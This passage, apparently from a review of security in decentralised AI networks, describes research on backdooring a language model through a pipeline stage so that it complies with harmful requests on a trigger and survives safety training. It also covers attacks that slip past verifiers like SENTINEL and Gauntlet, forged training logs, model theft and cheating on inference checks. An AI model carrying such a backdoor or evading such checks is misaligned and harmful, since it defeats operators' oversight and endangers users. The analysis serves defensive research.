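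The finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, as judged by a separate safety classifier. A model trained without an attack complied with about 20%, probably because fine-tuning itself had weakened its safety training. The error on the finance task barely changed, so the honest participants would have had no reason to look for a problem.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, as a careful operator might before release. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the harmful requests. Safety training did erase it when they inserted the whole backdoor at the start, so gradual insertion made the backdoor harder to remove as well as harder to notice.

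The attacker needs to know the base model and exactly which layers it will hold. In an open network, the base model is normally public. An attacker who doesn't know its stage in advance could prepare a version of the backdoor for each one, with extra work. The experiment covers one small model and one dataset. Each stage also ran on only one machine, so there was no clean copy of the attacker's layers to compare or average with its own.

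Data filters would miss this attack because every training document is clean. An employee can sabotage a centralised company, but outsiders don't normally hold part of its model during training. In an open network, a stranger can hold part of the model by joining, so the threat is new in the sense that it depends on open membership.

### Checking the signals between stages

Networks could check each stage by having a second machine repeat its work, but this would take up half of their computing power. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses less computing power. The researchers are all from Pluralis Research, which develops decentralised training. In their method, several workers hold copies of each stage and process different data, and trusted machines called verifiers inspect everything that passes between stages.

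For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average m of the activations h:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × (average of h over the workers in round t)

β is 0.9 for activations, so older rounds count for most of the average. A similar average, with β at 0.8, covers the gradients. The verifier measures how far each worker's signal lies from the running average in four different ways, and flags any worker outside the usual range. A worker normally loses its place after five violations, though an extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban and 100 clean rounds earn back one violation.

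Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this with a model of 600 million parameters, 16 stages and eight workers per stage, two of them malicious. Without verification, many attacks on activations ruined training. The final loss, a measure of error, rose from 3.82 to as much as 11.76 when attackers sent only zeros. With SENTINEL, the loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84 for every activation attack in this set-up. The verifiers also caught an attacker who knew the method and tried to drift slowly away from the average.

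Other attacks slipped through.

| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Loss for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.82 with no attack |
| Flipping the sign of 1% of gradient values | 0% | 3.99 | 3.82 with no attack |
| Gradients with noise designed to look normal | 75–79% | 3.94–3.97 | 3.82 with no attack |
| Noise added to activations, 256 workers | 26% | 3.98 | 3.90 when it caught all attackers |
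| Noise added to activations, 1.2 billion parameters | 0% | 3.74 | 3.72 when it caught all attackers |

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and they prove that the damage to training is proportional to the detection threshold. The claim of little harm is fair for most rows of the table, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means that the model assigns about 16% less probability, on average, to the correct next token. A miner paid to train the charity's model could cause that much damage indefinitely without being removed.

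SENTINEL also raises false alarms. In a test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, only 37.5% of the workers it flagged during one attack were malicious. On a network with slashing, honest miners would lose their stakes because of such errors. In the largest test, with about 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, 95% of the flagged workers were malicious, but SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers.

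The method also requires honest verifiers, honest workers in the first and last stages, and honesty from everyone in the first 1,000 rounds, when the verifiers learn what normal looks like. It also requires that malicious workers make up less than half of each stage. The researchers ensured this by placing exactly two attackers among the eight workers at each stage. If a network assigned 32 attackers among 128 workers at random, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one of the 16 stages had four or more attackers.

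The paper gives a formula for how many attackers random assignment can tolerate with a chosen degree of confidence. With p stages, d workers per stage and an acceptable failure probability ε, the number must not exceed

dp/2 − p√((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages, eight workers per stage and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a negative result, so it provides no guarantee. To guarantee safety when a quarter of the workers are malicious, each stage would need about 47 workers, or roughly 750 in total. The formula is conservative, so somewhat fewer might be enough in practice.

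SENTINEL checks the signals between stages but not the step in which workers with copies of the same stage average their updates. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined it with Krum and Bulyan for that step, and training still worked, with final losses of 3.87 and 3.88. The attackers tampered only with the signals between stages, so the test showed that the defences are compatible but not whether they stop attackers who also tamper with the updates.

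SENTINEL's developers acknowledge that it does not cover backdoors, and nobody appears to have tested it against Ersoy and colleagues' attack. Small, gradual changes to one stage might well stay within the normal range on ordinary text. A verifier would have to detect the difference when the trigger appeared, and the trigger might not appear until after training.

### How open training runs screen contributions

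Two decentralised training projects, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, accepted only approved participants. INTELLECT-1 trained a model with 10 billion parameters over the internet, and Psyche Consilience trained one with 40 billion. Templar let anyone join and relied on Gauntlet, which scores each miner's update by how much it reduces the model's error.

Gauntlet combines that compute-intensive test with simpler checks. In every round, a validator checks whether updates arrived on time and in the right format, and whether each miner's copy of the model matches the validator's. Each failure multiplies the miner's score by 0.75, so eight in a row reduce it to a tenth of its former value. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, Lidin and colleagues report that validators could run the full test on five miners per round, while the 15 best-ranked miners contributed to the model. At least ten of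 the 15 updates therefore entered the model based only on the miners' earlier results and the simpler checks.

A miner could exploit this by building up a good ranking and then sending one destructive update. Lidin and colleagues point out that a single oversized update could disrupt the model before the miner's ranking falls. They therefore scale all updates to the same size before combining them, then keep only the sign of each number in the combined update, so that all the model's parameters move by the same small amount. They argue that more elaborate robust aggregation takes too much computing or slows the training.

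They observed that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious miners. But in a live run, nobody can be sure how many miners were attacking or what they were trying to achieve. Scaling limits only the size of an update, so a poisoned update of normal size still gets a full fifteenth of the influence.

The 72-billion-parameter run used the same approach with some changes. Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to their median size and accepted at most 20 miners per round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. On average, 24.4 miners submitted updates and 16.9 contributed to the model, so Gauntlet left out about 31% of submissions. That share doesn't measure how many miners were attackers, because some updates may have failed a check or looked like copies, but others were merely weaker. The organisers also kept spare miners ready to replace any who dropped out.

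The hardware requirement gives some protection against fake accounts. An attacker would need five of the 20 places in a full round, and at least 40 B200 processors, to supply a quarter of the updates. A quarter was the share of malicious answers in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments. A prankster could not afford that many processors, but a wealthy rival could. It is unclear whether a backdoor in such a run would need close to a quarter of the updates.

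The resulting model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. With that score, nobody can have sabotaged the training badly enough to ruin the model. It could still contain a backdoor, because backdoored models kept normal accuracy in the Fashion-MNIST test and normal error in the pipeline attack.

Gauntlet has the same weakness, because it rewards updates that lower the model's error on random samples of text. A miner could train on its assigned data plus some poisoned documents and still send an update that lowers the error. Gauntlet allows extra data by design, since it usually improves the model. It is not known whether such an update would leave a lasting backdoor after being averaged with 15 or more honest ones, but a controlled test could answer this.

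The main text of the Covenant-72B report describes no such test. Lidin and colleagues simulated two miners for the earlier run, but neither was trying to poison anything. The intermediate and final versions of Covenant-72B are public, so outsiders can search them for backdoors, but they would have to guess what a trigger might look like, and finding nothing would not rule out a backdoor.

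## Experiments on model theft and credit for work not done

A miner can cheat a network by taking someone else's work, without damaging any model. In the housing charity's training job, a miner could download a rival's finished submission and upload it again for the reward. Once the model is answering tenants' questions, a competitor could train a copy on its answers. If the network splits the model among many machines, someone could keep rejoining under new names until they have collected every part.

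Copying a submission is a form of free-riding, and copying a model through its answers is model extraction. Both are amplified threats. Collecting a split model's parts is a new threat because it depends on strangers being able to join the network and hold a part.

### Copying a trained adapter

Miners who adapt a large model rarely retrain all of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter:

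W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the adapter. If W is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix and r is 8, W contains 16 million numbers, while B and A together contain 64,000.

Lui and colleagues tested four defences against adapter theft: watermarking, commit–reveal, proof-of-learning and a zero-knowledge proof. On a laptop, they trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, using 200 role-play conversations. The model takes up about 14 gigabytes, but the valuable part is the adapter, which takes up about 10 megabytes and can be copied in seconds. Watermarking trains the adapter to give recognisable answers to a few chosen prompts. Commit–reveal establishes when each miner had its adapter, and proof-of-learning keeps a record of the training.

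| Defence | Detected the theft | Error on new conversations | Time to protect | Extra storage | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.710 | – | – | – |
| Watermarking | Yes | 1.924 | 893 s | 0.005 MB | under 0.001 s |
| Commit–reveal | Yes | 1.710 | 6,247 s | 12.9 MB | 0.050 s |
| Proof-of-learning | Yes | 1.697 | 4,498 s | 0.007 MB | 0.010 s |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | 1.710 | 0.18 s | 0.0006 MB | 0.092 s |

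Watermarking was the only defence that clearly harmed the model. The model's higher error means that it assigned about 19% less probability, on average, to the correct next token.

The perfect detection rates are limited evidence because Lui and colleagues report only a yes or no for each defence, not the number of attempts or of honest miners wrongly accused. They describe the threat as including "minimally altered" adapters, but don't say whether the thief in their experiment altered anything. Alterations matter because changing one number in an adapter completely changes its hash, and further training might remove a watermark. Commit–reveal also can't stop a miner from submitting an adapter that someone else published last month.

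The times don't seem to cover the same work either. Hashing a 10-megabyte file takes a fraction of a second, so the 6,247 seconds for commit–reveal probably include the training, while the 0.18 seconds for the zero-knowledge proof can't include it. A laptop can't read a 14-gigabyte model from memory in a thousandth of a second, so the time for the watermark check must leave out the time the model needs to answer the prompts.

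### What a 0.18-second proof can show

Lui and colleagues write that their zero-knowledge proof verifies "properties" of the model without revealing its parameters, but they never specify which properties. The proof's small size doesn't indicate which, because they used Groth16, whose proofs are the same size however large the model is.

A proof of training would have to show that a stated procedure, applied to stated data, produced these particular weights. According to *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a proof for LoRA has to cover the model's predictions, the correction signals computed from its errors, and every update to the adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports an average proving time of 16.8 seconds per training step with r = 8. Lui and colleagues went through 200 examples four times and updated the adapter after every eight, so proving all 100 steps at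 that rate would take 28 minutes. Proving times depend on the model and the hardware, but those are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 9,000 times. Checking such a proof takes under a fifth of a second on a laptop, so the miner does nearly all of the computation.

Proving a result is easier than proving the training behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a way to do this in which the order of the steps matters. An auditor chooses a measure of quality, such as the error on legal questions. The trainer then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights θ. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts S, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. Finally, the trainer proves that

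v = L(f(S; θ))

Here f is the model, L is the chosen measure and v is the claimed score. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. That is over 200 times longer than 0.18 seconds, even though the models are only about a fifth of the size of Qwen2.5-7B.

The 0.18-second proof therefore almost certainly doesn't cover running the model once, let alone training it. It may show only that the miner knows the numbers that produce a published hash, or that a score calculated beforehand is high enough.

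None of these statements would reveal a theft, because someone who has copied an adapter can commit to it and prove its score as easily as its owner can. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove how the trainer arrived at the weights. The method would suit the charity, which wants to know that the model works, but the network couldn't use it to decide whom to pay. Even a full proof of training could be copied along with the adapter unless the proof identifies the account that did the work.

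### Keeping a log of the training

Proof-of-learning avoids most of this cryptography. It assumes that honest training leaves a trail that takes a lot of computation to fake. Lui and colleagues' catalogue lists it as the security guarantee of Gensyn's computing network.

The trainer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. It also records which batches of data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares its own result, Ŵᵢ, with the next checkpoint in the log. The segment passes if

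‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The threshold ε allows for small differences, because processors don't all round numbers in the same way. Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier normally checks a sample.

Lui and colleagues can't have timed the published proof-of-learning method in their adapter test. Their extra storage for proof-of-learning was 7 kilobytes, far too little for even one 10-megabyte checkpoint. A laptop also can't repeat a training step of a 7-billion-parameter model in the 0.010 seconds they report for verification. Their result may apply to some lighter check, but it is weak evidence about the published method.

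Proof-of-learning is also evidence only that a miner did the training, not that the resulting adapter is good. A miner who honestly trained an adapter on useless data would have a valid log, so validators would still have to test the adapter.

### Forged logs and the replies to them

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced the method, counts a forgery as dishonest if it takes less computing than the original training. A thief has an advantage here because the finished model is already available. An ordinary training step is

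Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇L(Wᵢ₋₁; X)

An honest trainer starts with the data X and computes the next checkpoint from it. A forger can instead make up two neighbouring checkpoints and adjust X until a training step from the first ends close enough to the second. Repeating this produces a path that ends at the stolen model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented an attack of this kind within months, but it works only if the forger can alter the training data. The charity could rule it out by publishing a hash of its dataset and requiring miners to use only that data. This defence wouldn't be possible on a network that lets miners bring their own data.

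A forger can also exploit spot checks. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes logs that contain impossible updates but still pass verification. For example, if the verifier recomputes only the largest updates, a forger can make those genuine and invent the rest. The forgery takes more computation when the verifier checks a larger share of the updates.

A miner can also forge a log to hide which data they used. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if two logs with different data lead to the same model, nobody can tell which examples trained it. A miner who had used tenants' private letters could then present a log that omits them.

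Later methods are meant to make forgery harder. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for odd jumps in the error or in the size of the weight changes, and doing the compute-heavy retraining only for a few suspicious segments. The verifier has to see the whole log, including the data, so the method would need a confidential version before anyone could use it on case files.

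*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that trainers commit to their settings and data batches before they start, because a forger can't work backwards from a model that doesn't exist yet. Committing in advance doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data during training. It also fails against a thief who copies a finished adapter and then claims to be starting work, so a network would need everyone to commit before there was anything worth stealing.

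A thief could also start the log from the stolen model. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) treats this trick as already detectable by verifiers and focuses on forgers who start honestly, then fake either the data or the training algorithm. The starting point is especially easy to check with adapters, because an untrained adapter normally has no effect on the base model.

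These replies block particular forgeries but don't establish that every forgery costs more than honest training. A network that pays for training would need that guarantee, or at least a bond large enough to cover the difference.

### Copying a model through its answers

Lui and colleagues also tested model extraction, again with a small Fashion-MNIST classifier. The attacker sent the classifier 500 pictures with added noise and trained a copy on its outputs. The researchers ran the attack three times without a defence and three times with each of five defences.

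| Defence | Accuracy of the copy | Time to make the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.32% | 8.60 s |
| Detecting suspicious query patterns | 15.84% | 30.96 s |
| Watermarking the answers | 14.88% | 8.78 s |
| Limiting queries per customer | 20.35% | 8.73 s |
| Adding noise to the answers | 13.29% | 8.62 s |
| Varying the answers to similar queries | 16.30% | 8.65 s |

The original model was right 84.89% of the time, and random guessing among the ten types of clothing would be right 10% of the time. The attack therefore barely worked, even when nothing blocked it. Five hundred labelled pictures are normally enough to train a much better classifier on this dataset, so the problem is probably how the attacker chose the pictures or trained the copy.

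The results reported by Lui and colleagues don't support their conclusion that networks should degrade their answers instead of restricting access. They rank added noise as the best defence and query limits as the worst. But limiting queries can't give an attacker more information than unlimited access, yet the copy was five points more accurate with the limit than without it. If chance or some detail of the set-up can produce a five-point difference, the two-point advantage of added noise isn't evidence that it works. The limit also hardly slowed the attacker down, which suggests that 500 queries rarely reached it. The researchers also didn't measure how much the noise would harm honest customers.

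There is better evidence that extraction can work. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on prediction services (2016), language models and translation systems (2020), and a commercial language model (2024). The 2024 attack recovered one of the model's layers with a limited number of queries. These attacks were all on conventional services, so they don't show how much easier extraction becomes when nobody sees all the queries.

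A miner who serves a complete model already has its weights, so the miner can copy the model without querying it. Keeping a model secret from the miners who run it requires dividing it among them.

### Collecting a split model piece by piece

Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research, which also developed SENTINEL, argue that nobody will pay the huge cost of jointly training a large model unless the participants can later charge for its use. That becomes impossible if one of them can take the weights and sell access elsewhere.

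Pipeline parallelism helps at first, since each machine holds only one stage of the model. But an attacker can save a copy of its stage, leave, and return as a new participant in the hope of getting a different one. Suppose a model has S stages, the network keeps R copies of each, and the attacker controls a share p of the machines. If the network assigns places at random in each round, the chance of having seen every stage after n rounds is

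[1 − (1 − p)^(Rn)]^S

If a model is split into 16 stages with eight copies of each, an attacker who controls 1% of the machines has a 75% chance of collecting every stage within 50 rounds and a more than 99% chance within 100. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack.

The defence is to keep changing the stages so that parts copied at different times don't fit together. For example, one stage might multiply its input by 6 and the next multiply the result by 5, for a total of 30. The network picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages now multiply by 12 and 2.5, which still makes 30. After another change with the number 3, they multiply by 36 and 5/6. An attacker who copied the first stage before both changes and the second stage after them gets 6 × 5/6 = 5 instead of 30, and can't repair the model without knowing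 that the missing factor is 2 × 3.

In a real model, the random number is an invertible matrix M. If V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U is the first of the next, the network replaces them with VM and M⁻¹U. The model's output stays the same because

(VM)(M⁻¹U) = VU

The two machines at the boundary both know the latest M, and are supposed to delete it after use. An attacker who holds neighbouring stages in consecutive rounds could still match them, so newcomers have to wait for two rounds before joining. In transformers, the design behind most language models, some connections skip over layers, which ties each stage to both of its neighbours. The attacker then needs all the stages within three consecutive rounds. The chance of getting them in any one such window is

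[1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S

Long and colleagues state that the scheme is secure only if most participants are honest, but by their formula the honest share must be much larger than a bare majority. In the example with 16 stages and eight copies, an attacker with 1% of the machines has about two chances in 100 million of succeeding within 1,000 rounds. An attacker with 2% of the machines has a 0.02% chance, and one with 5% has a 98% chance. At one change every 30 seconds, 1,000 rounds take a little over eight hours. Long and colleagues advise keeping 3pR below about 0.2, which in this example means the attacker must have less than 0.8% of the machines.

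The formula assumes that the attacker gets new places in every round. Long and colleagues also propose keeping machines at the same stage and admitting those that have waited longest, which should lower the risk. But nobody can check that a machine has deleted its matrices, so a machine that stays at one stage and secretly records them could match parts from rounds that are far apart.

### How the changing stages performed in tests

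Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. At standard 32-bit precision, the models' performance hardly changed. At lower precision, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, but keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk solved this. They estimate that making a change every 30 seconds makes answers take 3% longer and use 10% more processor memory.

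Training also worked with matrices that rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, ended with almost the same error as without the changes, and training took 1.6% longer. Matrices that stretched the data more than slightly made training worse. The method also restricts the choice of training algorithm. The widely used Adam keeps an average of squared gradients, which the network can't convert when the weights change, so Long and colleagues used a newer algorithm called Muon.

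They then tried the attack themselves, joining layers of Llama 3.2 1B from different rounds. The combined model performed about as badly as an untrained one. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch, and at least 80% for a stricter quality target. A thief would still save some computing, but most people could not afford even 60% of the cost of training a very large model.

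An attacker may be able to repair the stolen parts with less effort. If the same input passes a boundary in two different rounds, the attacker can compare the signals and calculate the missing matrix. In the example with single numbers, an input of 1 leaves the first stage as 6 at the start and as 36 after two changes, which reveals the factor of 6. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same input is unlikely to come up twice. An attacker could force a repeat by sending identical false signals from an earlier stage, but Long and colleagues expect the network to detect this by comparing machines.

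Long and colleagues don't discuss an attacker who is also a customer. Such an attacker could submit the same long text on different days, and with eight copies of the model, about one in eight submissions would pass through any given machine. The text would be a normal query, so there would be no false signals to notice. This might make the matrices much easier to recover, but their experiments don't test it. They ran all their tests on a single machine, without real participants or connections between them.

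The scheme offers no protection against extraction through queries either, since anyone who pays can collect the model's answers.

### A model that nobody can inspect

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method "prevent[s] the ability to inspect or disable model weights". Outsiders couldn't examine the model for unwanted behaviour, and someone could use the method to run a harmful service without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation. The researchers suggest that a varied group of participants monitor what the model does and enforce rules for its use. Those participants would presumably earn money from the model, which would give them a reason to keep it running.

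The secrecy also makes sabotage harder to investigate. If a miner planted a backdoor in a split model with changing stages, the other participants could test the model's answers but, unlike with Covenant-72B, could never search all its weights. The changes might obstruct the pipeline backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues built, because their attacker prepared its alterations for the base model's original weights. But an attacker who was present from the start and kept every matrix could convert the alterations to match.

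## Tests of whether the promised model was run

Even if a network protects the housing charity's model from theft and sabotage, a miner might not run it as promised. A miner who charges for the full model can answer tenants' questions with a smaller one and keep the difference. The miner can also quantise the model, storing its numbers at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 14-gigabyte model to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a much cheaper graphics card. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other shortcuts, such as skipping layers, ignoring the early part of a long conversation or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

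Customers of centralised services also face the threat that a provider will run a different model from the one promised, and an open network makes this worse by paying anonymous miners for each request. Comparing samples of text doesn't help much, since Song reports that such tests fail when a provider substitutes another model in 20% of cases or fewer. But an open network has an advantage over a closed service, because other miners can repeat the computation if the weights are public.

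### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that both run the promised model on the same input rarely get identical results. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that if a difference changes the choice of a single token, every later token changes too.

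In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 and compared 3,584 internal values. Only 1,240 matched exactly. A network therefore has to accept small differences, and a cheater can try to stay within the accepted margin.

The margin for rounding error is hard to set. Song calculated the largest error that rounding alone should cause in each operation. Under a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, errors exceeded those limits in 2,268 of 3,024 measurements of two operations, by a factor of up to 31, although nobody had cheated.

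Limits of the same kind can also be too loose. A language model looks back at all earlier tokens, but many of them hardly affect the next one. Song simulated a cheater that skipped the least important tokens while keeping the output within half of the permitted error. On texts of 32,768 tokens, the cheater saved 52–55% of the computation. Recording one extra number for each part of the calculation reduced the saving to 33–37%. These figures are upper bounds, because the simulated cheater knew in advance which tokens it could skip.

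The parties also have to agree on what the promised model is. Many people run files that a third party has quantised. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. None recorded everything needed to recreate a file bit for bit from the full-precision weights, because all of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler's floating-point settings. Even so, in a trial with four collections, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files on standard PC processors after supplying two missing details.

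The charity can publish the hash of one exact file so that miners know what to run, but the hash doesn't show whether the person who quantised the file also tampered with it.

### Repeating the work

A language model writes one token at a time, and the processor has to read the weights from memory for each one. A verifier already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens together, which is much faster. Wang and colleagues estimate that the verifier does about 1% of the work of the original inference, but the share was somewhat higher in their own timings. For a 512-token question and a 128-token answer, the inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifier's pass took 33, or 2.6%. Their formula for this share divides the prompt length by the total length, which would give 80% here, so the timings are better evidence.

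The miner first publishes a Merkle root, a single hash that fixes a long list of values and lets anyone check later whether a particular value was on the list. The verifiers recompute the values and publish roots of their own. Only then does a random draw select the values they must disclose, so a verifier who skipped the work has nothing to show. If a fraction α of a verifier's values is wrong, the chance that n draws miss every wrong value is at most

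(1 − α)ⁿ

With a tenth of the values wrong, 70 draws reduce this chance to about 0.06%.

Wang and colleagues allow for rounding by comparing each number's exponent, which gives its rough size, separately from its remaining digits. On the two honest machines, the exponent differed for only one of the 3,584 values. When the miner ran a quantised version, the exponent differed for 596 values (17%), well above the 5% limit. However, another condition looks faulty because it requires more than 75% of the values with differing exponents to show a large deviation. The honest machines would fail this condition because their only mismatch was small.

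In tests on ten machines, the protocol caught more than 99.9% of runs with 8-bit quantisation and every answer the miner had cut short. It also caught more than 99.8% of forged outputs, in which a small model generates the answer and the full model only processes it. The internal values are then genuine even though the full model didn't generate the text, so the verifier checks whether it would have chosen the same tokens. This works if the full model always picks the most likely token, but if it picks at random among likely ones, the network must also fix the random numbers in advance.

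The protocol assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest, but a small committee judges each answer. If 30% of the verifiers in a large network are dishonest, a random committee of five has a 16% chance of a dishonest majority. A miner whose answer the committee rejects can appeal to a larger one. For a committee of 21, the chance of a dishonest majority falls to about 2.6%.

Appeals protect honest miners from false accusations, but a miner has no reason to appeal if a dishonest committee approves its bad answer. Wang and colleagues would let any honest verifier submit a cryptographic proof of the error, but such proofs take far more computing than the inference, and the 1% estimate does not include them. Recomputation also reduces privacy, because verifiers of the model's first layers receive the tenant's whole question.

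TOPLOC, an earlier method from 2025, needs less data. According to Wang and colleagues, the miner records 128 values from the model's last layer for every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. Someone with a copy of the model then repeats the calculation in one pass and checks that the results match within a tolerance. Wang and colleagues object that users have to trust whoever runs this check. DiFR, another method of this kind, separates 4-bit models from honest ones with an AUC above 0.999, according to Song. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

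### Checking only when someone objects

Optimistic verification avoids most of this work. The network accepts an answer unless someone disputes it within a set period, and whoever is wrong loses some of their stake.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to settle disputes between two servers, at least one of which must be honest. The servers compare their results halfway through the computation. If the results match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this halves the disputed part each time, so a computation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. A referee then has to repeat only the step where the servers first disagreed.

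An honest miner could lose a dispute under this procedure because of rounding, since the first disagreement might be a harmless difference in the last digit. Verde, a dispute system for machine learning, avoids this by making all machines do the arithmetic in the same order. According to Song, this slows 32-bit inference on a single processor by 58–98%. The approach therefore reduces checking but makes every answer slower.

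Someone also has to look for errors. If miners rarely cheat, checking rarely earns a reward, so rational verifiers stop checking and cheating becomes safer. A dispute also cannot undo the harm if a tenant has already acted on the answer. For example, the tenant may have missed a deadline by the time the network takes the miner's stake the next day.

### Checking random parts of the computation

Song proposes a method for providers who want to keep their weights and hidden instructions secret. The provider commits to the weights and to the values the model computes while answering. A random draw then selects some operations, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that each result is within the permitted rounding error.

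If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, the chance that k draws all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ at 50% and 105 draws, this is about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheater could generate many proofs in private and publish only one that passes, but even after 2⁶⁴ attempts the chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹. The full method makes 105 draws in each of three groups, which cover the prompt, the answer and the choice of tokens.

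These tiny probabilities apply only to cheating above the threshold. At the default threshold of 50%, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 draws instead of 315, so the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

Where the values are checked also matters. A layer-boundary check compares only what passes from one layer of the model to the next. Song compared this check with one that covers every matrix multiplication, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives the share of the computation that each check flagged as bad, weighted by the compute each operation uses. The last column also counts an operation as bad if the work leading up to it was bad.

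| Cheat | Layer boundaries | Every multiplication | Also tracing earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 76% | 68% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit calculation | 3% | 68% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights and calculation | 38% | 68% | 100% |
| Skipping every second layer | 38% | 23% | 97% |
| The same, with zeros in the gaps | 38% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Looking back at only 16 tokens | 0% | 8% | 100% |

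With a 50% threshold, the layer-boundary check would catch only the smaller model and the 4-bit weights. It would miss both 8-bit versions, both kinds of layer skipping, and the last cheat in the table, in which the model ignores nearly everything the tenant wrote. Wang and colleagues, who also compared values between parts of the model, had more success detecting 8-bit models. They set their limits from the differences they observed between honest machines, which can be much smaller than the worst possible rounding error.

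Filling the gaps with zeros works because zero times any weight is zero, so the skipped multiplications appear correct. Song's tracing rule is meant to stop this, but the paper's results table has it flagging 98.7% of the computation, while the text gives 38%. With the default threshold, the network would catch the cheater if the table is right and pay it if the text is right.

Even with tracing, the guarantee does not cover some cheats. For example, a provider could compute the first few layers properly and fill the later ones with zeros. Song estimates that this could skip about 70% of the work of reading a long prompt while the flagged share stays near 4%. Song calls this cheat exotic and has not measured how much it would harm the answers.

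The detection tests used six prompts with 48 generated tokens each and only simulated 8-bit arithmetic. The evidence on false alarms is broader, as Song found none among 392,928 operations on two small models once PyTorch's default setting was changed.

The 0.6-billion-parameter model took 5.5 seconds to answer. Producing a proof with 153 draws took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long. An earlier version with all 315 draws took about 1,000 times as long as the answer. Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which would roughly double the total computing time if each proof took 103 times as long as its answer.

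### Following one path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues have a much faster test. The server commits to the value of every artificial neuron in the model. The client picks a random neuron in the last layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input. At each step, it checks

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the neuron's value, aᵢ are the values that feed into it, wᵢⱼ are the promised model's weights, and φ is a fixed function. For example, suppose two neurons with values 2 and 3 feed into a third with weights 0.5 and 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The third neuron's value should be 4, so the client rejects the answer if the server committed to 4.6.

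Checking one neuron at random would be even simpler, but Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models usually appear only in the late layers. A random check would often land on an early neuron and pass even if the wrong model was run. Following a path also ties the answer to the client's question.

This evidence takes milliseconds to prepare, while full proofs can take minutes. But the formal guarantee applies only when the server's model behaves substantially differently from the promised one. A good quantised copy behaves almost the same, so the guarantee may not cover the most tempting way to save money. Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. The test detected every switch between very different models, and several natural attempts to forge the values failed, though an attacker with more time might find a better forgery.

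The disclosed values also reveal some information about the model. This doesn't matter if the weights are public, but the method would need changes before the charity could use it with a secret model.

### Proving every step

A full cryptographic proof covers every operation, so a miner cannot hide a shortcut in an unchecked one. Anyone can verify the proof without the weights and, unlike with attested hardware, without trusting a chip maker. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Solberg replaced the floating-point model with an integer version that always gives the same result for the same input.

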